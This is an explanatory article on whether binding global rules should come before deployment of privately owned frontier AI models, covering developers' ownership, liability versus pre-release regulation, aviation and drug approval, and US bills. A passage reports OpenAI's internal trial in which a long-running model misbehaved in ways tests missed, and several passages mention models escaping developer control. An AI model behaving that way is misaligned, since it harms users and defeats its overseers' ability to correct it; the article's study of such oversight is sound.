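# Should global rules for AI come before deployment when frontier systems are privately owned?

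## Who owns frontier AI and what kinds of rules exist

A frontier model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model at or near the highest general capability of its time. The best models of 2026 write software, answer expert questions in many fields and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build and own these models. Each company decides when a new model is ready for use, within the laws of the places where it does business. No binding international rule governs that decision. Governments, companies and outside researchers disagree about whether one should, and whether it must be in place before more capable models arrive.

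The word "general" in the definition excludes a program that plays chess better than any human but does nothing else. "Of its time" means that a model can leave the frontier without changing, because better ones have appeared.

### From training to public use

A company that wants to sell an AI assistant for office work starts with a neural network, which is a very large mathematical function full of adjustable numbers. These numbers, called weights or parameters, are random at first, and training adjusts them. A program feeds the network a stretch of text, has it predict the next fragment, measures the error, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce that error. Thousands of chips repeat this for weeks or months over an enormous body of text. Later, people and automated graders score the model's answers, checking for example whether code runs or advice is sound, and further training pushes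 the weights towards behaviour that scores well.

The company ends up with a file of numbers. Nobody programmed the model's abilities by hand, so the engineers have to test the model to find out what it can do.

Deployment means putting the model to use, and the first users usually work for the company. Its engineers have the new model write code, run experiments or look for faults in other models. This internal deployment can begin well before any customer hears of the model. Release comes later, when the company offers the model to the public through an app and to other businesses through a connection that lets their software send it questions. Because the weights stay on servers that the company controls, the company can watch for misuse, close an account, add a filter or withdraw the model.

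The company could instead publish the weights, which makes the model an open-weight model. Anyone with enough computing power can then run and alter it, and the company can no longer take it back, because deleting the original download doesn't delete the copies. A large example is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, those would take up 2.8 terabytes and fit on an ordinary external disk, though running the model takes far more fast memory than a home computer has. Moonshot said at the time that K3 beat every rival except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. That was the company's own ranking, from one month in a year when AI was changing quickly, but it places an open-weight model close to the frontier.

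Whether a developer releases a model's weights affects which safeguards remain available. According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, developers now combine protections in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards, so that one failure does not undo the rest. A developer that has released the weights cannot monitor what happens on other people's machines, and anyone with a copy can try to train the protections away. The 2026 edition found that misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

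### Who builds the models

In this debate, "privately owned" means not owned by the state. The term covers both privately held companies, whose shares are not traded on a stock exchange, and listed companies, whose shares anyone can buy. Confusingly, listed companies are also called "public". The table shows the main developers as they stood in December 2026.

| Developer | Models | Headquarters | Ownership |
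|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT | San Francisco, United States | Privately held |
| Anthropic | Claude | San Francisco, United States | Listed on Nasdaq |
| Google | Gemini | Mountain View, United States | Part of Alphabet, a listed group |
| SpaceX | Grok | Starbase, United States | Listed on Nasdaq; AI is one business among several |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Hangzhou, China | Privately held, with some state-backed investors |
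| Moonshot AI | Kimi | Beijing, China | Privately held |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | GLM | Beijing, China | Listed in Hong Kong |
| MiniMax | MiniMax | Shanghai, China | Listed in Hong Kong |
| Alibaba | Qwen | Hangzhou, China | Listed in New York and Hong Kong |

Meta, the publicly traded Californian company that owns Facebook, also trains large general models. No authority certifies which developers are at the frontier, so any list of them has uncertain boundaries.

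Anthropic priced its first public share sale on 18 November, and the sale closed two days later (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI has filed confidentially for a listing (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*), but its chief executive, Sam Altman, has since postponed it, calling the present an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*).

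Grok began at xAI, a company Elon Musk founded, and is now part of SpaceX, his rocket and satellite business. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to the US securities regulator, gives the company's address as Starbase, Texas. AI brought in $7.6 billion in the third quarter, more than the Starlink satellite internet service, according to Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, although part of that money came from leasing out computers and not from Grok. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London, while the parent company is Californian. A British rule could reach the laboratory's staff and offices directly, but the parent makes the decisions about the group's products.

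The Chinese companies in the table are the best-known publishers of open-weight models. Zhipu, formally Knowledge Atlas Technology, listed in Hong Kong in early 2026. The Beijing government's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026) describes it as the world's first listed company whose main business is general-purpose models. MiniMax followed in January, and by June both firms were preparing second listings in mainland China, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026). Moonshot may be next. Osawa's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* cites a Chinese media report that the company has applied, after a restructuring to unwind its overseas holding company structure.

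DeepSeek is a private company with the Chinese state among its shareholders. The investors in its latest funding round include the state-owned China Mobile and China Telecom, according to registration records cited in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. State capital reportedly supplied 27% of the round. The vehicle that holds the round's investors owns about 17% of DeepSeek, so on these figures the round's state-linked investors hold less than 5% of the company. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*, finds that the founder, Liang Wenfeng, still has control. Investors in this round received no votes, according to 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. In the earlier round, the only investor to receive votes was a national AI fund with a small stake. Share records don't show how much influence Beijing has by other means.

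### Four kinds of rule

People who call for "rules for AI" may mean any of four kinds of rules, which differ in who makes them and whom they bind.

A voluntary undertaking is a public promise that a company writes, interprets and can usually rewrite. No authority can enforce the promise as such, but a regulator may be able to act against a company for lying to customers or shareholders about keeping it.

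A technical standard is an agreed specification of how to test, measure or manage something. Committees of specialists write these standards, and many of the specialists work for the companies that will use them. The International Organization for Standardization, whose members are national standards institutes, has published one on how an organisation should manage its AI systems. A standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Standards still matter in practice because a legislature that wants companies to test their models needs somebody to specify the tests.

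National law binds companies directly. A legislature passes it, or gives an agency the power to make detailed rules, and regulators and courts enforce it with fines and orders. The European Union's AI Act belongs in this category because the 27 member countries have given the Union power to make law that applies inside their borders. A company that sells a model there answers to European authorities under the Act, not to other states. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing from a British research institute, gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the European Commission can begin enforcing the Act. IISD notes that in a small number of jurisdictions, some voluntary practices for managing AI risk are starting to become legal requirements.

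A treaty is an agreement between states. Governments negotiate the text, and it binds only the states that ratify it, which means formally accepting its obligations. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek cannot ratify a treaty because they are not states.

A single requirement can take all four forms. Suppose developers should test every new model, before release, for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. A company could promise on its website to run the test. A standards committee could turn it into a procedure with agreed questions and scoring. Under a national law, a regulator could fine a company that skipped the test or forbid the release. In a treaty, governments would promise one another to require the test at home.

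Because of that last step, a treaty reaches a company only through a state. If the United States ratified such a treaty, the hypothetical company in San Francisco would in most cases have no new duty until Congress passed a statute or an agency used powers it already held. Somebody would also need the staff and authority to check compliance. Some constitutions shorten this process. Dutch courts, for instance, can apply certain treaty provisions without a separate statute, but those provisions still get their domestic force from the Dutch constitution. If the United States did not ratify the treaty, it would not govern what the company does on American soil, however many other countries had joined.

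Every developer in the table has its headquarters in the United States or China. Other states can make rules for what these companies sell or do on their territory, but only those two countries have the head offices in their jurisdiction.

### Three questions in one

Whether global rules should come before deployment is really three questions, and a person can answer them differently.

Rules for AI can apply before or after a model is deployed. The strictest option is pre-deployment approval, which bars a company from deploying a model until an authority has judged it safe enough. A milder rule would require the company to test the model and report the results, but let the company decide whether to deploy it. The least restrictive option would let companies release models freely and make them pay for the harm their models cause. The timing also depends on whether "deployment" means internal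 use or public release. A rule that applies on the day of release does not cover the weeks or months in which the company's own staff have been using the model. Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer hold the model back.

Another question is whether the rules must be global. "Global" could mean every country, or only the very few countries where companies currently build frontier models. The reach of the rules is independent of their timing. One country could require approval before release without any treaty, and nearly every state could join a treaty that required nothing before release and only obliged governments to tell one another about accidents.

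Companies are releasing models now, and no treaty in force determines which models they may release. Interim safeguards are measures meant to reduce risk until an international rule exists. A company might commit to holding back a model that fails certain tests, or a government might pass a law for its own territory. Supporters of a global treaty have to say what should apply until it takes effect, while people who think a treaty is unlikely have to consider whether interim safeguards could be enough permanently.

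## The case for setting rules before release, and the case against

Most products can be sold without prior approval. A company that sells a faulty ladder must pay for the injuries, so it has a reason to make ladders well. Drugs and passenger aircraft need approval first. People who want rules for frontier models before release think the models should be treated like drugs and aircraft, and they argue from four premises: some of the harms cannot be undone, a developer cannot recall weights it has published, harm from a model crosses borders, and the developer does not bear the full cost of that harm. If all four hold, it is a mistake to wait for something to go wrong and then make the company pay.

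### Harm that nobody can undo or contain

Compensation works when money can roughly repair the harm, but it cannot repair an epidemic that began with a pathogen a model helped someone design. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a reply to the claim that regulating AI means giving up a strategic lead, quotes the argument that a slow danger like climate change leaves some room for trial and error, while people who lose control of an AI system might never regain it.

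Plenty of harm from AI can be remedied after release. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice, a court can value the damage and an update can fix the fault. The premise therefore supports checks on the few abilities that could contribute to a disaster, but gives little support to a licence for everything that uses AI. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, draws a similar line in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (2026). He separates "Powerful AI" from what he calls "Boring AI" and would allow most uses of Boring AI without prior permission.

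The premise about open weights is the firmest of the four because it is a fact about copying files. Its implications depend on the model, since permanent copies of a weak model do no great harm. A developer can also offer a model from its own servers for some months to see how people use it before publishing the weights. The premise is therefore a reason to set a higher bar for publishing weights than for selling access.

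The financial system gives the clearest example of how AI risks cross borders. Andrew Bailey is governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that watches for threats to the financial system. In 2026 he warned that many institutions now depend on the same few AI models and cloud providers. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Bogantes Zamora and Finlay, 2026) summarises his warning that one exploited weakness could spread rapidly. A bank in Nairobi could suffer the loss even though Kenya has no authority over the AI developer's head office.

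### What the developer would lose

The remaining premise concerns incentives, and economists worked out the theory long before AI. Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School compared liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused, with regulation that requires precautions in advance. His 1983 working paper, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984, names four conditions that determine which works better.

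The choice between regulation before release and liability after harm depends partly on who understands the risks better. If the company understands them better than the authority does, liability has the advantage because it leaves the choice of precautions to the company. Regulation works better if the harm could exceed everything the company owns, because the company has no financial reason to worry about harm it couldn't pay for. Regulation also works better when the company might never be sued, perhaps because the harm is spread thinly over many people or is hard to trace. Administrative cost usually favours liability, because courts act only when harm occurs, while a regulator has to check every company.

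The case for regulating frontier AI before release, rather than relying on liability after harm occurs, is mixed. Developers know far more about their models than governments do, which favors liability. But the largest harms could bankrupt a developer, and the victim of a cyberattack may be unable to prove that a model made the difference. Both problems favor regulation. Administrative cost matters less than usual because there are so few developers to check.

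A firm may skip a worthwhile precaution if it can't pay for all the harm it might cause. To use invented figures, if a new model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, the expected harm (the probability multiplied by the size) is $1 billion. A $500 million precaution, such as several more months of testing and repair, would cut the chance to 0.2% and the expected harm to $200 million. The precaution is worth taking for society because it prevents $800 million of expected harm. But the firm has only $20 billion to lose. If the disaster happens, the firm goes bankrupt and the victims bear the other $80 billion. The precaution therefore reduces the firm's own expected loss by only $160 million (0.8% of $20 billion), which is less than the precaution costs, so the firm declines it.

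| Who is deciding | Expected loss without the precaution | Expected loss with it | Gain | Worth $500 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $1 billion | $200 million | $800 million | Yes |
| Firm with $20 billion to lose | $200 million | $40 million | $160 million | No |
| Firm with $62.5 billion to lose | $625 million | $125 million | $500 million | Breaks even |
| Firm with $100 billion or more to lose | $1 billion | $200 million | $800 million | Yes |
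| The same firm, if victims would win only half the time | $500 million | $100 million | $400 million | No |

Larger assets solve the problem in this example, and some developers are now very large. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). A company worth that much has ample reason to avoid a $100 billion judgment. The argument from inability to pay is therefore weaker for the biggest developers, though their share prices could collapse before victims collect anything.

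The argument holds if the harm is larger. If the harm is $5 trillion and the probabilities are the same, the precaution would be worth $40 billion to society but about $7.7 billion to a company with $965 billion to lose, so that company would refuse a precaution costing $10 billion. The bottom row of the table shows that a rich firm also behaves like a poorer one if it expects to escape half of the claims.

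Insurance could also change the small firm's decision. If an insurer covers the full $100 billion and can see whether the firm has taken the precaution, it will charge roughly $1 billion without it and $200 million with it, leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit. The $800 million saving exceeds the price of the precaution, so the insured firm takes it. But the firm would not buy this policy by choice, because the policy and the precaution together cost $700 million, while going uninsured and careless costs $200 million in expectation. The law would have to require insurance before release, which is also a rule that comes before deployment. Economists call the underlying difficulty, that a firm may be unable to pay for all the harm it causes, the judgment-proof problem. Shavell examined compulsory insurance and minimum asset requirements as remedies in a 2005 article. An insurer of frontier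 models would have to judge the precaution and price the risk with no record of past claims.

A regulator has the same problem. In the example, everyone knows that the precaution cuts the chance to 0.2%. Suppose instead that the regulator requires the wrong test, which also costs $500 million but cuts the chance only to 0.9%. The expected benefit is then $100 million, so society loses $400 million. This is the main economic argument against early rules, and Shavell accepted it. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) finds that regulation falls short because regulators lack knowledge, that liability falls short because firms escape suits or cannot pay, and that using both is generally better than using either alone. A modest compulsory check, with liability for whatever it misses, fits that result better than a detailed rulebook or lawsuits alone.

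### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a general problem with regulating new technology. Early on, people can still change a technology's course, but they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow", because businesses, jobs and habits have grown up around the technology and the people who depend on it resist change.

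Both sides can use the Collingridge dilemma to support their case. The bioethicist Wendell Wallach wanted governance to begin "upstream," before a technology becomes entrenched. The Technology Liberation Front blog post *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) treats his view as a restatement of the dilemma and objects to such calls for early control.

Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that people who cite Collingridge tend to skip his own solution to the dilemma. He thought that society should favour technologies and decisions that it can easily correct after a mistake, and should keep several options open. A developer following that advice would offer a model to a limited group from its own servers and be slow to publish the weights. Collingridge also preferred many small units to a few very large ones that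 need specialised, expensive infrastructure. Frontier AI depends on such infrastructure, so his work gives some support to critics who fear that strict rules would leave the technology in even fewer hands.

History suggests that the dilemma is real but can be overcome. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that control often caught up with technology. Countries cut pollution from cars, for example, after millions of dirty ones were already on the road. The article counts this as success only where nature was resilient enough to avoid sudden collapse or irreversible damage, and it is disputed whether AI would leave similar room for error. The article also finds that civil aviation and nuclear power were well controlled despite incomplete knowledge, because engineers could build in several layers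 of protection and a limited number of competent organisations ran the systems. Frontier models also have few operators, at least until a developer publishes the weights, but they fit the article's description of a difficult case, a technology with "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined" capabilities. Governments therefore have a better chance of controlling frontier AI now than they may have later, but they have only a rough idea of what to control.

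Early rules have already gone wrong in small ways. Frazier points to bills in Utah and Washington State that would make companion chatbots remind users, in some cases every hour, that they are using AI. Nobody knows whether the reminders work, and users may learn to ignore them along with more important notices. A more serious case concerns when a rule applies. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that current rules only partly cover a company's own use of its models, even though lawmakers meant some of these rules to deal with loss of control. One reason is that research is exempt but deployment is not, and the boundary between the two is blurred.

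These examples count against particular ways of writing a rule. A legislature could give a law an expiry date, as Frazier recommends, and collect evidence on whether it works. It could also define deployment to include internal use and let an agency update the tests. The objection is harder to meet in a treaty, because many governments would have to agree to each correction.

### Amodei's change of position

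Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also used to argue against setting rules too early. As late as January 2026, in an essay that Frazier quotes, he warned that it is "very easy to set rules about the wrong things" when a technology is advancing fast. Five months later he called for binding rules. His *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, explains the change as a response to evidence.

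In 2023 and 2024, he writes, it was clear that AI might one day help to produce biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but it was unclear what form the risk would take or how to test for it. A law written then would probably have created pointless work and missed the real danger. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy. With a fixed list of requirements, items that turn out to matter little can take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks are not on the list. Laws are also harder to rewrite than company policies. So Anthropic backed transparency laws, including one in California in 2025, under which developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. It hoped that the information would help lawmakers write better rules later.

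Amodei now thinks the time has come to set rules before release. His main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose cybersecurity abilities, he argues, could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security. He wants independent experts to test the most powerful models for a few specified dangers, and he wants government to be able to block or reverse a release, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration can ground unsafe aircraft.

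His reasoning answers Collingridge fairly directly, since he would regulate once the harm is recognisable but before the industry is too entrenched to control. This fits some of the dangers on his list better than others. He treats the cyber risk as established, but says that biological risks "may soon follow" and thinks that serious risks from AI acting on its own may not be far behind. For the biological and autonomous risks, he is asking for rules ahead of the evidence, and has to rely on the argument that nobody could undo the harm.

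The accusation of self-interest predated the essay. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). Regulatory capture means that an industry, or its leading firm, bends regulation to its own advantage. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that the essay would revive the charge. The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* did so, arguing that stricter rules would entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors. In August 2026 Sacks mocked the idea as "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for long queues. He expected models to wait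 in line for approval while China adopted no such constraint.

Two Chinese scholars, Yao Xu and Guo Borui, give the most detailed account of how mandatory safety testing would benefit Anthropic commercially. Their article, Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), observes that Anthropic already pays for expensive safety testing. A law requiring everyone to do the same would cost it little, while startups, universities and open-source developers would face large new bills. Anthropic's reputation for safety would also be worth more to investors.

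Amodei replied on X that Anthropic designs its proposals to slow the leaders and help smaller rivals. He noted that California's law exempts companies below $500 million, and that the tests Anthropic favours would be stricter for frontier models than for weaker ones. According to Frazier, startups dispute that such exemptions spare them the burden. Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, sided with Amodei on the principle. He wrote that food safety rules are easier for big chains to follow, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off.

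Anthropic may well profit from the rules it proposes, and those rules may also reduce risk. The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He's Building God* describes the industry's chief executives as financially interested parties but still calls for stringent regulation of their products. The Fudan criticism is too broad, since a threshold based on computing power would exempt most startups and university laboratories. The criticism is stronger when applied to a company catching up with the market leaders. That company would cross the threshold just as it became a serious competitor, and it would have less revenue to pay for the same tests.

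The demand for testing before release does not depend on Anthropic's motives. Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's minister for science and technology, and Rebecca Finlay, head of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by large technology companies, jointly led the discussions on safe AI at a United Nations meeting in Geneva in July 2026. In September they wrote that developers should release new systems only after independent tests against agreed capability thresholds. They also want developers to publish their safety protocols, and clear monitoring and reporting of incidents after release.

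### What delay costs

Holding back a useful model also does harm, though the victims are harder to identify. Somebody may die of a disease that the model would have helped cure. Amodei himself warns how slow approval can become. A new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through American or European regulation, partly because regulators assume that most candidates will fail, and he wants the process sped up for medicines that AI discovers.

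The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) takes the argument much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building AI far beyond human ability to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, which in this case is ordinary mortality. If such an AI could cure ageing, people who survived its arrival might live for many centuries, a gain that can outweigh a very large risk. In his simplest model, launching the AI raises the average life expectancy of people now alive even if the chance that it kills everyone is as high as 97%.

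That figure depends on a deliberately narrow moral view. Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, which excludes the loss of all future generations, and his simplest model leaves out many considerations that his later ones add. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Even many of Bostrom's own models favor reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, so his argument counts more against a long approval process than against a check before release.

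A more practical objection is that testing alone cannot find everything wrong with a model, so a developer also has to put it to use. The best published evidence is OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes giving some staff limited, monitored access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model misbehaved in ways that the existing tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model and the monitoring, then restored limited access. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

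This is good evidence that passing a test does not prove a system is safe. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) concludes that because prevention always leaves some risk, companies and governments also need ways to learn from failures together and respond to them.

OpenAI's internal exercise is weaker evidence for early public release. OpenAI learned from it because access was limited and the company could stop. Public release would have brought more varied uses and probably more discoveries, but it would also have exposed more people to the faults. If OpenAI had published the weights, it could not have paused use. A rule that applied only at public release would not have affected the exercise, while one that required approval for all internal use might have prevented it, which is a reason to allow small supervised trials.

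Bogantes Zamora and Finlay want monitoring after release, and OpenAI calls testing beforehand essential, so the disagreement is mainly about who decides whether a model is ready for wider use. OpenAI made that decision itself, with its own money at stake. Shavell's analysis gives a reason to involve someone else when the possible harm exceeds what the company could pay for.

### Global rules or host-country rules

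Irreversible harm and poor incentives are reasons for some competent authority to check a model, but they do not show that the rules must be global. A national authority could do the checking. Every leading developer has its headquarters in the United States or China, so two national laws could in principle cover the current frontier.

A single government can already affect access to AI models worldwide. In June 2026, days after Amodei's essay, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for foreign users, including foreign nationals inside the United States. Anthropic could not easily separate these users from the rest, so it switched the models off for everyone, as the Fudan article recounts. The government acted without a treaty or a settled procedure. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) traces the episode to a phone call from Amazon's chief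 executive, Andy Jassy.

The episode also shows why other countries might want a global rule. They had no say in the decision. According to a press report that Kahn cites, the British government later began to study how losing access to American models would affect its economy. Countries in that position worry both that a host state will allow the release of a dangerous model and that it will cut off access to a useful one. Lawmakers in the host state answer to their own voters, and their laws don't protect outsiders against either risk.

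Some proposals start with one country or a group of countries and expand from there. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies first notify their own government of planned frontier training runs. Later they might have to make a case that a run is acceptably safe, or even get approval for it. The paper also proposes international bodies, modelled on those for nuclear technology, to work alongside the national rules. Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would coordinate standards and admit other countries as they met its conditions. He hopes the whole world would eventually join, but the coalition would at first leave out China, one of the two host states. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay instead want the United Nations to draw up a common safety baseline from existing principles and standards, which each country could then adapt.

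For checking existing models, American and Chinese participation matters more than the number of other countries that sign. Wider membership would give the countries exposed to the harm a voice, and would matter more if developers moved or new ones appeared elsewhere, but it would take longer to negotiate. If the United States or China waited for everyone to agree before acting, its companies would keep releasing models without checks that its government could have required alone.

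## How pre-deployment approval works and where it fails

A government that wants to approve AI models before release has to decide what triggers the requirement, what evidence the developer must hand over, who tests the model for particular dangers, and whether an official or a court decides how much doubt is acceptable. It also has to decide what conditions, if any, to attach to the approval and how to withdraw it. Regulators of aircraft and medicines settled these points long ago, and the AI bills now in Washington borrow from both.

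### Aircraft and medicines

A manufacturer that wants to sell a new airliner in the United States applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a type certificate, which approves the design. The two first agree on which safety rules apply. If the design has a feature that the rule-writers did not foresee, the FAA adds a special condition for it. The manufacturer then shows that the design meets each rule, through calculations, laboratory tests and flights, and pays for most of the work. No single fault may bring the aircraft down, and a catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", which FAA guidance puts at about one in a billion flight hours. After certification, the FAA can order repairs to every aircraft of the type or ground them all.

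Before testing a drug on people, a company must file its laboratory and animal results with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It may start human trials after 30 days unless the agency objects. The trials usually grow from a few dozen people to hundreds and then thousands. The company runs them, and the agency's own reviewers examine the data. By law the company must supply "substantial evidence" that the drug works, and the agency weighs the benefit against the risk for a stated use. Approval comes with conditions, such as warnings on the label, a further study or limits on who may prescribe the drug. Even so, Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after the FDA approved it, because a trial had shown that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

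The standards of proof in these regimes are hard to transfer to AI. An agency can weigh a painkiller's benefit because people take it for pain, but the same frontier model may be used to draft a tax return and to search a bank's software for flaws. Aircraft engineers prove their figure by combining the known failure rates of separate parts rather than by flying for a billion hours, but nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts that fail independently.

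The timing of approval transfers better to AI. Aviation and drug regulators both step in before a product is sold. A prototype aircraft needs an experimental certificate before it may fly, and a drug needs clearance before its first human trial.

### The checks that the FAA left to Boeing

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check everything itself, so the law lets it delegate. Boeing employees carry out many of the checks on the FAA's behalf while Boeing pays their salaries.

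Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX, a revision of an airliner from the 1960s. MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high, and it relied on one sensor at a time. During development, Boeing made the software considerably more powerful, and some of the FAA officials responsible for the aircraft did not know. False sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

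The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of American and foreign regulators, concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to independently assess Boeing's certification plans for it. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey cited in the House transportation committee's final report (2020), 39% of the responding employees who did checks for the FAA perceived undue pressure.

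The FAA had delegated for decades while flying became very safe, so delegation alone doesn't explain the crashes. But the people doing the checks depended on the company for their careers, and news of a late change did not reach the officials who needed it. Both problems could easily recur with AI. Developers keep training a model after its first tests, connect it to new tools and give it more time to work on a task, so the model customers use may differ from the one evaluators saw.

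### Four American designs

Members of Congress are considering three proposals to check frontier models, and Anthropic published its own design in June 2026. None of the four is law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service). The table draws on Amodei's essay for Anthropic's design and on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) for the three congressional proposals.

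| Step | Anthropic, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests or assesses | A government agency or authorised private bodies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Must an authority agree before release? | No, but government could block a model after the tests | No, but government could block a dangerous model | Yes | The model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block it |
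| Does it reach internal use? | Not stated | Yes, through company safety plans and emergency orders | Approval attaches to release | Yes, tests come before internal deployment |

Amodei's design requires tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model only on the basis of one or more of these risks. He also wants protection against political favouritism in those decisions.

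The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, gives the most detailed public account of procedure. It describes the July version, whose requirements apply to a company that has more than $5 billion in revenue, has recently spent at least $10 billion on AI development, and trains a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The company must write, publish and follow a safety plan, register with a new official in the Commerce Department and undergo a yearly audit. It must also publish a report on the model's abilities and risks by the time it deploys the model.

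A company of this size must hire a government-licensed, independent verification organisation. The verifier can see unredacted records at any time. It assesses whether the company has reduced catastrophic risk enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh it. A risk counts as catastrophic if the model could materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

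The verifier cannot stop a release. If it finds a catastrophe is imminent, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who can suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the Secretary can renew the final order only on a new finding. If the company contests the order, the Secretary must justify it at a hearing, and the company can then go to court. Defying an order could cost the company $10 million a day.

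Tests will often be inconclusive. When they are, the company may release the model under the FRONTIER Act, because the government has the burden of proof and cannot meet it. Under a licensing law like the MONITOR Act, the model stays on the company's servers until someone shows it is safe enough. A drug regulator would also withhold approval if tests were inconclusive. Who has the burden of proof therefore matters more in practice than how many tests are required.

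The FRONTIER Act also differs from the aviation standard in comparing benefit with risk. An airline can't fly a less safe aircraft just because the route is profitable. Under a benefit test, a very useful model could be approved despite a higher chance of disaster than a less useful one. That may be right if the people who benefit also bear the risk, but with a cyberattack or an epidemic they mostly won't.

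#### Who should do the testing

Fathom, an advocate of independent verification, favours competing licensed verifiers because they can improve their methods without waiting for a new statute, and the government can revoke the licence of any whose work fails. The drawback is that the developer chooses and pays its verifier. A verifier with several clients depends less on any one of them than a Boeing employee did on Boeing, but it still has a reason to avoid a reputation for strictness. The July bill would require a congressional watchdog to report each year on whether the verifiers remain independent of the industry.

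A government tester does not depend on clients, but it needs enough staff. The proposals rely on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a think tank's commentary on one of these proposals, observes that an approval requirement would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI can keep pace with every release. It adds that with roughly five frontier laboratories to cover, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing. That seems right for the present number of developers, provided that Congress funds salaries high enough to attract evaluators whom the laboratories also want to hire.

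The SAFE AI Act draft would put government evaluators inside the companies. Some companies have already begun doing this with private evaluators. Schiff's bill relies on private verifiers, but Schiff (2026) also argued, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, that legislation should require monitors on the premises of every company.

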